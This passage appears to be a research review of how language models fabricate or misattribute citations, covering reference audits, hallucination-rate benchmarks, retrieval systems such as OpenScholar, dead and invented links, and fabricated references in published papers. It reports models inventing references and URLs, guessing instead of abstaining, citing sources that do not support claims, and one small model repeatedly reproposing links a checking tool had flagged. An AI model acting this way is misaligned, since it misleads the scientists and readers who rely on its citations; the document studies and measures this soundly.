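A program compared each title with four indexes, and a person reviewed the near matches. A response counted as fabricated if no indexed paper had the title, and as verifiable if the title was real and an identifier led to the same paper. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4 per cent were fabricated and 30.9 per cent verifiable. Another 12.0 per cent gave a real title without a working identifier, and in 1.7 per cent the model declined. Of all responses, 14.9 per cent were correct in every field.

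Fabrication rates ranged from 10.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4 per cent for Ministral 3B, a very small model. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same developer. For example, Llama 4 Maverick gave a verifiable reference in 36.5 per cent of responses and Llama 4 Scout in 2.2 per cent. The five models released in 2026 did better than the rest, but still fabricated references in 35.3 per cent of responses.

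Llama 4 Scout had done much better in Naser's audit, where 50.6 per cent of its references matched a real paper at the stricter threshold. In that audit, the model could choose any important papers on a broad topic and did not need to supply an identifier. Topaz and colleagues required a source for one particular sentence, which rules out most of the papers a model remembers well. Some of the passages may have had no good source, since 50 of the 69 came from papers that cited a nonexistent source.

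Finding a real paper and describing it correctly turned out to be separate skills. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave verifiable references at almost the same rate, 77.6 and 76.6 per cent, but Opus 4.6 named the authors correctly in 78.7 per cent of these and Sonnet 4.5 in only 28.7 per cent. Opus 4.6 did best overall, with 54.6 per cent of its responses correct in every field.

### How declining changes the rate

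Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate partly because it declined 52.1 per cent of the requests, saying that it could not supply reliable details. It answered the other 47.9 per cent, so the share of its answers that were fabricated was

$$\frac{10.2}{47.9}\approx 21.3\%$$

The difference is easiest to see beside Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined. The table gives outcomes per 100 requests.

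| Outcome | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declined | 52.1 | under 3 |
| Fabricated a reference | 10.2 | 13.0 |
| Named a real paper | 37.7 | over 84 |
| Fabricated share of answers | 21.3% | about 13% |

Scientists who use every reference without checking would get slightly fewer fabricated ones from Opus 4.8 than from Sonnet 4.5. But Sonnet 4.5 would give more than twice as many real papers to scientists who check every reference, though they would have to correct most of the author lists.

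Declining helps most when a model declines the requests it would have got wrong. Opus 4.8 did not do this well, since about a fifth of its answers were fabricated. It may have been cautious about whole passages without being able to tell which references it remembered. Only one other model, Claude Haiku 4.5, declined more than 3 per cent of requests.

### How often leading models guess

Newer models still differ greatly in how willing they are to guess, according to tests by the company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the company's benchmark of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. The company revised the questions in October 2026. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

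$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{not attempted}}$$

This measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one, excluding the questions it answers correctly.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from November, put the rate at 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from three weeks earlier, put it at 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

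A low rate does not make a model the best source of facts. The company also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and this makes it possible to work out roughly how each model's answers divide up:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% |
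| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 4% | 38% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

When Claude Fable 5.2 lacks the right answer, it guesses more than half the time, but it gives fewer wrong answers than Opus 5.5 because it lacks the answer less often. Gemini 4 Argon gives 24 right answers for every wrong one, while Fable 5.2 gives between six and seven. However, Argon leaves half of the questions without a full answer.

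Developers can evidently change how much a model guesses without changing much of what it knows. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate had fallen from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. This partly supports Kalai and colleagues, who blame incentives more than missing knowledge for the guesses that survive later training. Scoring has moved a little in the direction they wanted. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on these questions a weight of 10 per cent in its main ranking of models and a low hallucination rate a weight of 5 per cent.

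Neither audit of references included Gemini 4, GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.2. A model that declines to answer a factual question may still fill in a missing coauthor, because a half-remembered reference gives it much more information to work from than a question it can't answer at all.

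## Does giving the model a search tool fix its citations?

A search tool fixes part of the problem. Search results include each paper's title, authors and identifier, so the model no longer has to recall them. This prevents most references to papers that don't exist and most errors in those details. Search does much less to ensure that a cited paper supports the sentence it is attached to.

### Tying a citation to a record

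In the least constrained setup, the model reads its search results and then writes the reference list itself, so it can get a reference wrong even when the search returned a correct record.

It is safer to design the program so that the model doesn't write references itself. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, a blog post by aarontay, describes a design in which the program gives every retrieved document an identifier, and the model writes only that identifier after a sentence. Ordinary code then checks that the identifier belongs to a retrieved document and replaces it with the reference stored in the database.

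Suppose the program puts ten numbered passages in the prompt, and passage 4 comes from *Transient Elastic Waves during Delithiation of Layered Oxides*, one of the invented battery papers. The model writes that ageing cells emit elastic waves and adds the number 4. The code then inserts the authors, title, journal and DOI. If the model writes 14 by mistake, the code finds no such passage and can reject the number. If it writes 7, the code inserts a complete reference to the wrong paper. The design therefore ensures that the cited source exists and that its details match the database's, but not that the source supports the claim.

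Some programs add citations after the model has written a draft. The model picks out the sentences that need a source and looks for a retrieved passage that fits each one. This fills gaps, but because the claims are already written, the model may cite a passage that is on the same topic without supporting the claim.

The AI Scientist uses a loop like this when its paper is almost finished. In each of up to 20 rounds, the model decides which citation is missing, searches Semantic Scholar for it, picks a result and notes where to cite it. The program then copies the database's entry into the reference list, but the list can still omit the most important paper.

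### Querying a database: GPTscholar

A model can also search a bibliographic database with a precise query. *Enhancing LLMs with Knowledge Graphs for Academic Literature Retrieval*, by Pires, Correia and colleagues, presents GPTscholar, a small prototype that calls the language model twice for each question. In the first call, the model writes a SPARQL query for DBLP, the computer science database, using a prompt that includes a sample query and a list of DBLP's supported fields. The program runs the query, merges duplicate entries and keeps about ten. In the second call, the model receives these records and writes the answer.

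Pires and colleagues wrote 40 requests, such as "Give me 3 papers authored by Wayne Xin Zhao", and used them to compare GPTscholar, which runs on GPT-3.5 Turbo, with GPT-3.5 Turbo without a search tool. They counted invented titles separately from real titles with wrong details.

| Outcome | From memory | With DBLP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests answered correctly | 5 of 40 | 22 of 40 |
| Publications named | 143 | 150 |
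| Invented titles | 51 (36%) | 6 (4%) |
| Real title, wrong details | 28 (20%) | 0 |

All six remaining fabrications came from the hardest kind of request, which asks for papers related to another paper, for example by having the same authors. Every wrong answer began with a faulty query. The model then had no useful records and presumably answered from memory, although the prompt told it to apologise if there was an error. More often, when a search failed, GPTscholar reported that it had found nothing, as it did for about 15 of the 40 requests.

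Writing the query is therefore the weak point. *FIRESPARQL* (Pan, de Boer and van Ossenbruggen, 2025) sorts the mistakes into two kinds. The query may have the wrong structure, with missing or extra triples, or it may have the right structure but name the wrong entity or property.

This was a small test of an old model, with requests that the developers wrote and graded. Even so, it measured hallucination, which most projects don't. Of the 14 studies of literature search that Adamidi and colleagues tabulated in 2026, only three reported a hallucination rate, and in one of those the models did no searching. GPTscholar also can't check whether a paper supports a claim, because DBLP holds no abstracts or full texts to compare with it.

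### OpenScholar

OpenScholar combines numbered passages, a large text database and a citation step after drafting. Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, first described it in a preprint, and Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) announced the journal version in February 2026. It answers a research question in five steps:

1. The program searches its own store of open-access papers, which it has cut into passages of 250 words. It also searches Semantic Scholar, using keywords that the model writes, and academic sites on the web.
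2. A reranker scores each candidate. For questions that need several papers, the program keeps ten passages, with at most three from any one paper.
3. The language model drafts an answer and marks its claims with passage numbers.
4. The model writes up to three comments on its own draft, for example that the draft leaves out a type of experiment. It searches again if material is missing, and revises the draft for each comment.
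5. The model looks for claims that still lack a source and adds citations from the retrieved passages.

Asai and colleagues ran these steps with existing models such as GPT-4o. They also trained a small model, OpenScholar-8B, on 130,000 examples, some of which they made by running the same steps with a larger model.

In this test, models without retrieval answered questions and listed the titles of their references. The table gives the share of cited papers that did not exist.

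| Model | Computer science | Biomedicine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.1% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.1% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.7% | 94.8% |
| OpenScholar-8B | 0% | 0% |

The paper's abstract puts the rate for GPT-4o at 78 to 90 per cent, although the detailed results for biomedicine are higher. Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026), a press release for the journal version, repeats the abstract's range. These rates are well above those in Naser's audit, probably because the questions were narrower. OpenScholar's model can cite only passages that the program has already retrieved, so its rate of zero is less impressive than it looks.

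Support is a better test of the system. Asai and colleagues score it with citation F1, which combines two shares. Recall *R* is the share of sentences needing a source whose citations support them. Precision *P* is the share of citations that support their sentence and aren't superfluous. Then

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If an answer has ten sentences that need a source and six have adequate support, *R* is 0.6. If six of its twelve citations are useful, *P* is 0.5 and F1 is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. The table shows the scores, out of 100, on 100 computer science questions, along with a score for how well each answer matched what experts said it should contain.

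| System | Correctness | Citation F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o alone | 45.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o with retrieved passages | 52.4 | 31.1 |
| GPT-4o with all of OpenScholar's steps | 57.7 | 39.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 41.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved passages | 46.7 | 26.1 |
| OpenScholar-8B | 51.1 | 47.9 |

Retrieval raised citation F1, which measures how well citations support the text, from almost zero to between 26 and 48. A system that never invents a paper can therefore still make many citation errors. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is somewhat too strict, because a sentence loses points if its source is cited only in the next sentence. PaperQA2, which also retrieves papers, had the same citation F1 as OpenScholar-8B (48.0) but was correct less often.

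Asai and colleagues also removed one step at a time. Without the reranker, citation F1 fell by about 20 points for OpenScholar-8B and 17 for GPT-4o. Without the final citation step, it fell by only 4 and 9 points. Citation quality therefore depended more on which passages the model was given than on checking the draft afterwards. The untrained Llama 3.1 8B did better with ten passages than with five, but worse with more than ten, and its citation F1 eventually fell to about 10.

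Sixteen scientists compared OpenScholar's answers with answers that other experts had spent about an hour writing. They preferred OpenScholar's answers to the experts' 70 per cent of the time when it ran on GPT-4o and 51 per cent of the time when it ran on its own 8B model, mostly because its answers covered more. They preferred the answers from GPT-4o without retrieval 32 per cent of the time. The scientists complained that some of the papers OpenScholar cited were outdated or less relevant than the standard work on the subject. Checking that a cited paper exists and supports the claim would not catch this problem.

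### Dead links and invented links

OpenScholar searches a database its designers control, while commercial assistants search the open web and usually cite a URL instead of a bibliographic record. A URL that doesn't open may belong to a page that has since disappeared, or the model may have made it up. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tell the two apart with the Wayback Machine, which has been archiving web pages for decades.

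Their program first requests each address and counts it as broken if the server doesn't respond or returns any error except "403 forbidden", which publishers often return to any automated visitor. It then looks up the broken addresses in the archive. If the archive has a copy from any date, the page once existed and the link is dead. Otherwise, the program counts the address as invented.

The archive never saved many real pages, and these will count as invented if the model cites them. A real address in which the model has changed one character will also count as invented, even though the source exists. An invented address, however, counts as valid if the site redirects unknown addresses to its home page. Rao and colleagues call their rates conservative lower bounds, but the rates could be too high or too low, so it is safer to treat them as estimates.

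The test covered about 23,000 web addresses that ten systems had cited in answer to 100 research questions. Depending on the system, 3.0 to 13.3 per cent of the addresses were invented, and 5.4 to 18.5 per cent were broken for either reason. Six of the ten systems are shown here.

| System | Addresses | Invented | Dead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 3.0% | 4.8% |
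| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 5.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |

The two deep research agents together invented 10.7 per cent of their addresses, compared with 4.8 per cent for the eight models with ordinary search. The agents' combined rate mostly reflects Google's agent, which supplied nearly three quarters of their addresses. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight ordinary models. The two agents differ even more in the number of invented addresses per report. Google's agent averaged about 15 out of 113, and OpenAI's averaged one or two out of 41.

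GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and their smaller versions together cited about 110 broken addresses, and the archive had no copy of any of them. A few dead links are to be expected, since some pages in a real search index will have disappeared. But Rao and colleagues suspect that these models wrote addresses that didn't come from their search results, although the researchers can't see inside the systems to check. An earlier study of medical citations had concluded that models with search avoid inventing addresses.

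Newer models had similar problems in a second test, which used expert questions from 32 fields. Of the web addresses each model cited, 8.5 per cent were broken for GPT-5.1, 9.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate ranged from 4.0 per cent in mathematics to 17.4 per cent in medicine.

### Letting the model check its own links

Rao and colleagues turned their test into a small tool called urlhealth, which labels a web address as live, dead, likely invented or unknown. They gave it to three models so that each could check its citations and replace bad ones before finishing an answer. The table shows the results for 435 questions as percentages of the addresses each model cited.

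| Model | Broken without the tool | Dead with it | Likely invented with it | Unknown with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 1.8% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 20.2% |

Rao and colleagues report that the tool cut broken addresses to under 1 per cent for all three models. Their breakdown supports this for Gemini and Claude, but for GPT-5.1 the dead and invented addresses add up to 2.4 per cent. The researchers also opened 600 of the unknown addresses in a real browser and found that 11 per cent were dead, which adds another one or two percentage points to each model's total. This is still a large improvement for a tool of 83 lines of code.

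Fixing citations with a tool also requires a model that acts on the results. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged. After up to 14 rounds of correction, 48 invented addresses remained.

The experiment measured only whether the links worked. A model can replace a broken link with any live page on the same subject, and nobody checked whether the replacements supported the claims.

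### Real sources that do not back the claim

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, tested the same models with and without web search and scored references separately from content. In each test conversation, a model answers a question and two follow-ups, citing a source for every factual claim. A judge program extracts the claims, finds the cited sources and reads their full text, including PDFs. For the reference, it checks whether the work exists and its details are right. For the content, it checks whether the source contains what the model says it does.

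In one failure, a model wrote that SimpleQA, a set of factual questions for testing language models, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists and the reference is correct, but SimpleQA requires questions whose answers do not change over time.

The table gives the percentage of claims that failed on research questions. Fan and colleagues based these questions on the abstracts of papers from 2023 or earlier.

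| Model | Reference failed | Content failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | 28.1 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, web search | 6.4 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 7.0 | 29.5 |

Search removed about four fifths of the reference failures for both models. It removed about two thirds of the content failures for Claude Opus 4.5, but less than a third for GPT-5.2, which still misrepresented its source in half of its claims.

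The gap between the models may come partly from their sources, since Claude cited more encyclopedic pages while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results, so GPT-5.2 may often have described papers it had not read. An encyclopedia page is easier to cite accurately, but scientists can seldom use one as a source in a paper.

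The judge is fairly reliable. In a check on about 120 claims, it matched human verdicts on content 87.9 per cent of the time, while two human annotators matched each other 92.5 per cent of the time. Search did not always help. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's overall failure rate was 33.5 per cent without search and 35.6 per cent with it. Between 3 and 20 per cent of the wrong references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation.

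### More searching, less support

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, ran 14 models as deep research agents on 130 questions. They checked whether each citation's link opened, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the specific facts. An LLM judged the last two. The table shows the percentage of citations that passed, for six of the models.

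| Model | Link works | Relevant | Facts supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

Links have become very reliable in this test, and only one of GPT-5.4's 2,159 failed. But the newer models were no better at supporting their claims, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both did worse than their predecessors. Nearly every citation leads to a relevant page, but for most of these models there is a 40 to 60 per cent chance that the page doesn't support the sentence citing it.

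The results fit those of Fan and colleagues quite well, considering that the questions and judges were different. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to support 23 per cent of its claims here and 30 per cent in Fan and colleagues' study. GPT-5.2 failed to support 41 per cent here and 52 per cent in their study, where it had reasoning switched on.

Some of the failures come from the scoring rules. Onweller and colleagues apply a citation at the end of a passage to every earlier uncited sentence in that passage. They also count a claim as unsupported if the judge is uncertain. A model that cites once per paragraph will therefore score worse than one that cites after every sentence.

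Onweller and colleagues then limited GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to between 2 and 150 tool calls, mostly searches and page visits. The table shows the percentage of citations whose facts were supported.

| Tool calls allowed | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

The average drop from 2 calls to 150 is 42 percentage points, while links and relevance stayed above 92 per cent throughout. Onweller and colleagues blame information overload: a model given too many sources mixes up which source contains which claim. The untrained Llama 3.1 8B also declined as Asai and colleagues gave it more passages, which is consistent with this explanation.

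The samples look small, however. A score of 78.6 per cent could be as few as 11 out of 14 citations, which would give a 95 per cent interval of roughly 52 to 92 per cent. Between 10 and 100 calls, where there were probably more citations, the drop was 9 points for GPT-5.4 and 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. A longer search may also lead a model to make more specific claims, which are harder to support. The evidence is enough to reject the assumption that more searching makes citations more accurate, but the 42-point figure is uncertain.

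Citation scores for deep research agents vary widely between benchmarks. According to Rao and colleagues, systems score between 78 and 94 per cent for citation accuracy on DeepResearch Bench, while the best system on DRACO, a benchmark from 2026, reaches only 65 per cent for citation quality. Onweller and colleagues took many of their questions from DeepResearch Bench, but the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models they tested scored only 39 to 77 per cent. The systems were not the same, but differences this large suggest that scores depend heavily on the scoring rules, so scores from different benchmarks are not comparable. Rao and colleagues also point out that DeepResearch Bench assumes the cited pages can be opened.

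### Which agent makes the mistake?

A deep research system often divides the work among several agents, which are separate runs of a language model with different instructions. Searchers condense web pages, researchers turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator plans the work and assembles the report. A claim can lose its source or change its meaning each time one agent rewrites another's text.

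Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, trace errors to the agent that introduced them by comparing each agent's output with only the material that agent received. If a researcher agent's notes contain an error and the orchestrator repeats it, they attribute the error to the researcher.

Suppose an agent receives three notes. Source 2 says that cracking particles emit elastic waves, source 3 says that fast charging cracks particles, and a note without a source says that cracked cells lose capacity. The agent could then make four kinds of mistake:

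| What the agent writes | Mistake |
| --- | --- |
| Elastic waves give an hour's warning of failure (source 2) | Hallucination, because no note mentions an hour |
| Cracked cells lose capacity (source 3) | Reliance on an uncited note |
| Fast charging cracks particles | Uncited output, because the agent dropped source 3 |
| Fast charging makes cells emit elastic waves (source 3) | Insufficient citations, because the claim also needs source 2 |

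Only the hallucination adds something that was not in the notes. The other three sentences may well be true, but a reader can't confirm them from the citations.

Hirsch and colleagues applied the method to the three highest-ranked open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench, using 20 questions and up to about 200 sentences per agent. The table shows the percentage of sentences with a mistake.

| Agent's task | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
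| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extract snippets from a page | 3.8 | 6.4 | not tested |
| Summarise search results | 62.0 | 0.9 | 14.9 |
| Write research notes | 70.8 | 46.6 | 50.0 |
| Write chapters | no such agent | 61.6 | no such agent |
| Assemble the report | 30.9 | 16.8 | 92.5 |

Agents that condensed a single page made few mistakes. AI-Q, Nvidia's system, is the exception in the second row because its searcher summarises all the pages from a search at once. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator probably did so badly because the system runs on a small model, gpt-oss-20b, at every stage. AI-Q and MS-Agent use stronger models for the orchestrator than for the researchers.

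AI-Q's researcher agents made mistakes in 71 per cent of their sentences, but much of what they write never reaches the final report. The orchestrator introduced 84.7 per cent of the errors in the final reports. About 31 per cent of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation problems. Most of the errors in the final reports therefore did not come from the first search.

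GPT-5 mini labelled the errors, and its labels matched human labels for 76 per cent of 50 sentences. That is good enough to show which agents do worst, but differences of a few points mean little.

Hirsch and colleagues then told the orchestrator not to use information without a source, and gave it the original snippets instead of the researchers' notes. These two simple changes raised the share of claims with adequate citations by about 5 percentage points and the precision of the citations by 3 to 7 points, without making the reports worse. Passing on the original text helps because the model has less to rewrite, as it does when references are copied from a database.

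Repeating this analysis on another system requires a log of what each agent read and wrote. Of the 24 runnable research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83 per cent had published their code, but only 38 per cent had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

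## How many fabricated references reach the published literature?

Tests of language models can't show how many fabricated references end up in print, because many authors find their own sources, and those who ask a model may delete the bad references before submitting. Reviewers and editors can remove others. In May 2026, two research teams published audits of reference lists, each covering about 2.5 million papers. Both found that fabricated references had risen steeply since 2023, but for biomedical papers, one team's estimate is about 24 times the other's.

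### Counting the rise above an old error rate

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 111 million references from four archives for *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. Three hold preprints, which are papers posted before peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds biomedical journal articles, and the researchers took a random tenth of its recent papers.

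A program looked up each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and found 95.1 per cent of them. The rest were mostly non-academic sources or titles that the program misread. Removing the non-academic entries with GPT-4o-mini lowered the unmatched share to 2.33 per cent, and a second attempt at reading the titles lowered it to 1.54 per cent. Finally, the researchers searched Google Scholar and accepted a reference if they found a clear match or if several papers cited a work with the same title.

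Even after these steps, some references in papers from before ChatGPT had no match because of damaged formatting or obscure sources. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022, then rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues treat the earlier level as their method's error rate and count only the excess as fabrication.

Suppose 1,000 of every 100,000 references had no match in 2022, and 1,270 have none in 2025. The estimate is then 270 fabricated references per 100,000, or 0.27 per cent, though nobody can tell which of the 1,270 are fabricated. Any fault that affects old and new papers equally cancels out, but anything else that has made references harder to match since 2022 also counts as fabrication.

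| Archive | References examined | Estimated fabricated share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues put the total for 2025 at 146,932, assuming that the trend continued to the end of the year. PubMed Central supplies nearly two thirds of the August figure, so the total depends heavily on the biomedical rate, which the other audit puts in doubt. The SSRN count also looks too low for its rate. If SSRN's references were spread evenly over the study period, 1.91 per cent of one month's references would be about 7,500.

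The researchers consider the total a lower bound because they check only whether the title exists. A real title with invented authors passes the check. The rule for Google Scholar also allows an invented title to pass if several papers have already copied it.

### A few per paper

Most of the increase came from papers with a handful of unmatched references among many real ones. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points over the study period, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by 0.1 points. This pattern points more to authors accepting a few suggestions from a model without checking them than to wholly machine-written papers.

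Rates of fabricated references were highest in the social sciences and computer science. arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing also tended to have more fabricated references (a correlation of 0.44). The authors responsible tended to be less experienced. On arXiv, the last author of a paper with fabricated references had published 62 per cent fewer papers before 2023 than the last author of a comparable paper.

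Screening removes only some of these references. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected, in which the fabricated share of references reached 2.2 per cent by August 2025. Even so, they estimate that 78.8 per cent of the fabricated references submitted to arXiv got through. They also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to the versions that journals later published, which still contained 85.3 per cent of the fabricated references. That figure may be somewhat high if it includes real but obscure references, which authors had no reason to remove.

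A journal's prominence offers limited protection against fabricated references. In PubMed Central, rates were markedly lower in the top tenth of journals by impact and markedly higher in the bottom tenth, but in between they ranged from 0.11 to 0.24 per cent with no clear trend.

### Who gets the credit

To study fabricated references as a group without knowing which ones they were, Zhao and colleagues gave each unmatched reference a probability $p$ of being fabricated and a probability $q=1-p$ of being an ordinary failure. With the invented figures above, $p$ would be 270/1,270, or about 0.21, for a reference from 2025. For references that did match, both are 0. They then fitted the equation

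$$Y=a+F+D+\beta p+\theta q+\text{error}$$

Here $Y$ is the trait under study (such as how many papers the cited author has published), $a$ is a constant, and $F$ and $D$ adjust for field and date. The coefficient $\beta$ estimates how much $Y$ differs between a fabricated reference and a comparable real one.

The names in fabricated arXiv references were 22.2 per cent less likely than usual to belong to any known researcher. The researchers whose names did match had 68.8 per cent more publications and 58.3 per cent more citations than the authors in comparable real references, and were 6.4 percentage points more likely to have male names. This fits Naser's finding that models asked for references tend to name famous papers. Some of the gap could come from the matching method, though, because it accepted a match only if the citing paper was close in subject to the named author's work, and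 a prolific author's work covers more subjects.

A fabricated reference probably adds little to anyone's citation count, at least in a database like OpenAlex, which creates no link when the cited work is missing. The valid references in the same papers matter more for citation counts, and they also favoured productive and highly cited authors, compared with references in papers of the same field, month and length of reference list. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models suggested many of these valid references too. Inexperienced authors may also cite the best-known names because those are the ones they know.

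### Confirmed cases in biomedical journals

Topaz, Roguin and colleagues published the other audit as a letter in *The Lancet*, titled *Fabricated citations*. In an interview in Chinese with 林 (2026), published in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, Topaz explained that the project began with his own mistake. He had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and had checked the references himself, but a journal editor questioned one of them, and it turned out to be a nonexistent paper that the chatbot had added.

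*Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (Practical Neurology, 2026) describes an audit of 2,471,758 open-access papers in PubMed Central, dated from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. The papers contained 125.6 million references, and the team checked the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier. A program picked out references whose details did not match the record for their identifier, then searched for the cited work in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A mismatch counted as an ordinary reference error if the work was in any of these databases, and as a fabrication if it was in none.

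The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | about 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (last quarter) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

Of the affected papers, 91 per cent had only one or two fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues also found fabricated references spread thinly across papers. In the worst case that Topaz and colleagues describe, a paper on urinary-diversion surgery, 18 of 30 references were fabricated. The audit also found that the rate was 57 per cent higher in review articles than in other papers. Reviews have longer reference lists, so the risk per reference may be no higher, but clinical guidelines often rely on reviews.

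Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) quotes criticism from Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. She said that the letter reporting the audit left out considerable detail about its methods, although the team had validated its AI-assisted approach on 500 records. Topaz put the system's accuracy at 91 per cent. If this means that 91 per cent of the flagged references were fabricated, the audit found about 3,700. The team did not estimate how many fabricated references the system missed.

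The audit can't determine the cause either, which might be careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct, or paper mills, businesses that sell ready-made papers. Both teams place the sharpest rise in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Topaz attributes the delay to the 100 to 200 days that a biomedical paper usually takes from submission to publication. But that can't explain the same delay on arXiv, where papers appear without going through a journal. Zhao and colleagues point to the arrival of AI search and research assistants that write citations automatically. Search tools make each reference less likely to be invented, but the number of invented references could still rise if the tools lead many more authors to take references from a model.

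### Why the two audits disagree

Zhao and colleagues' sample from PubMed Central has 19,245,787 references in 374,807 papers, or about 51.3 per paper. Their fabrication rate of 0.27 per cent therefore implies

$$0.0027\times 51.3\times 10{,}000\approx 1{,}400$$

fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 57 in the *Lancet* audit. The two figures come from different dates, but this makes the disagreement worse, because the lower figure is the more recent one and both teams found rates rising. Zhao and colleagues estimate more fabricated references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone than the other team found in three years.

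Checking only references with identifiers could explain most of the gap. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, describe the requirement as a DOI or a PubMed identifier, but under either description the audit leaves out about 28.5 million references, or 11.5 per paper. Fabricated references are probably much more common among the omitted references. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article argued that authors seldom supply PubMed identifiers, and that publishers and PubMed Central add most of them later by matching each reference to a record. A reference to a nonexistent paper has no record to match, so it would normally get no identifier and the audit would skip it. The audit would catch it only if it carried another paper's identifier, either through a bad match or because a model had supplied one. This is consistent with Topaz and colleagues'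 report that the identifiers on the references they flagged led to unrelated papers.

This explanation requires surprisingly few fabrications. The gap is about 1,330 references per 10,000 papers, or 0.133 per paper. Spread over the 11.5 references per paper that the audit skipped, this comes to

$$\frac{0.133}{11.5}\approx 1.2\%$$

Someone could test this explanation by manually looking up 2,000 references that have no identifiers. If it is right, about 23 of them should turn out to be fabricated.

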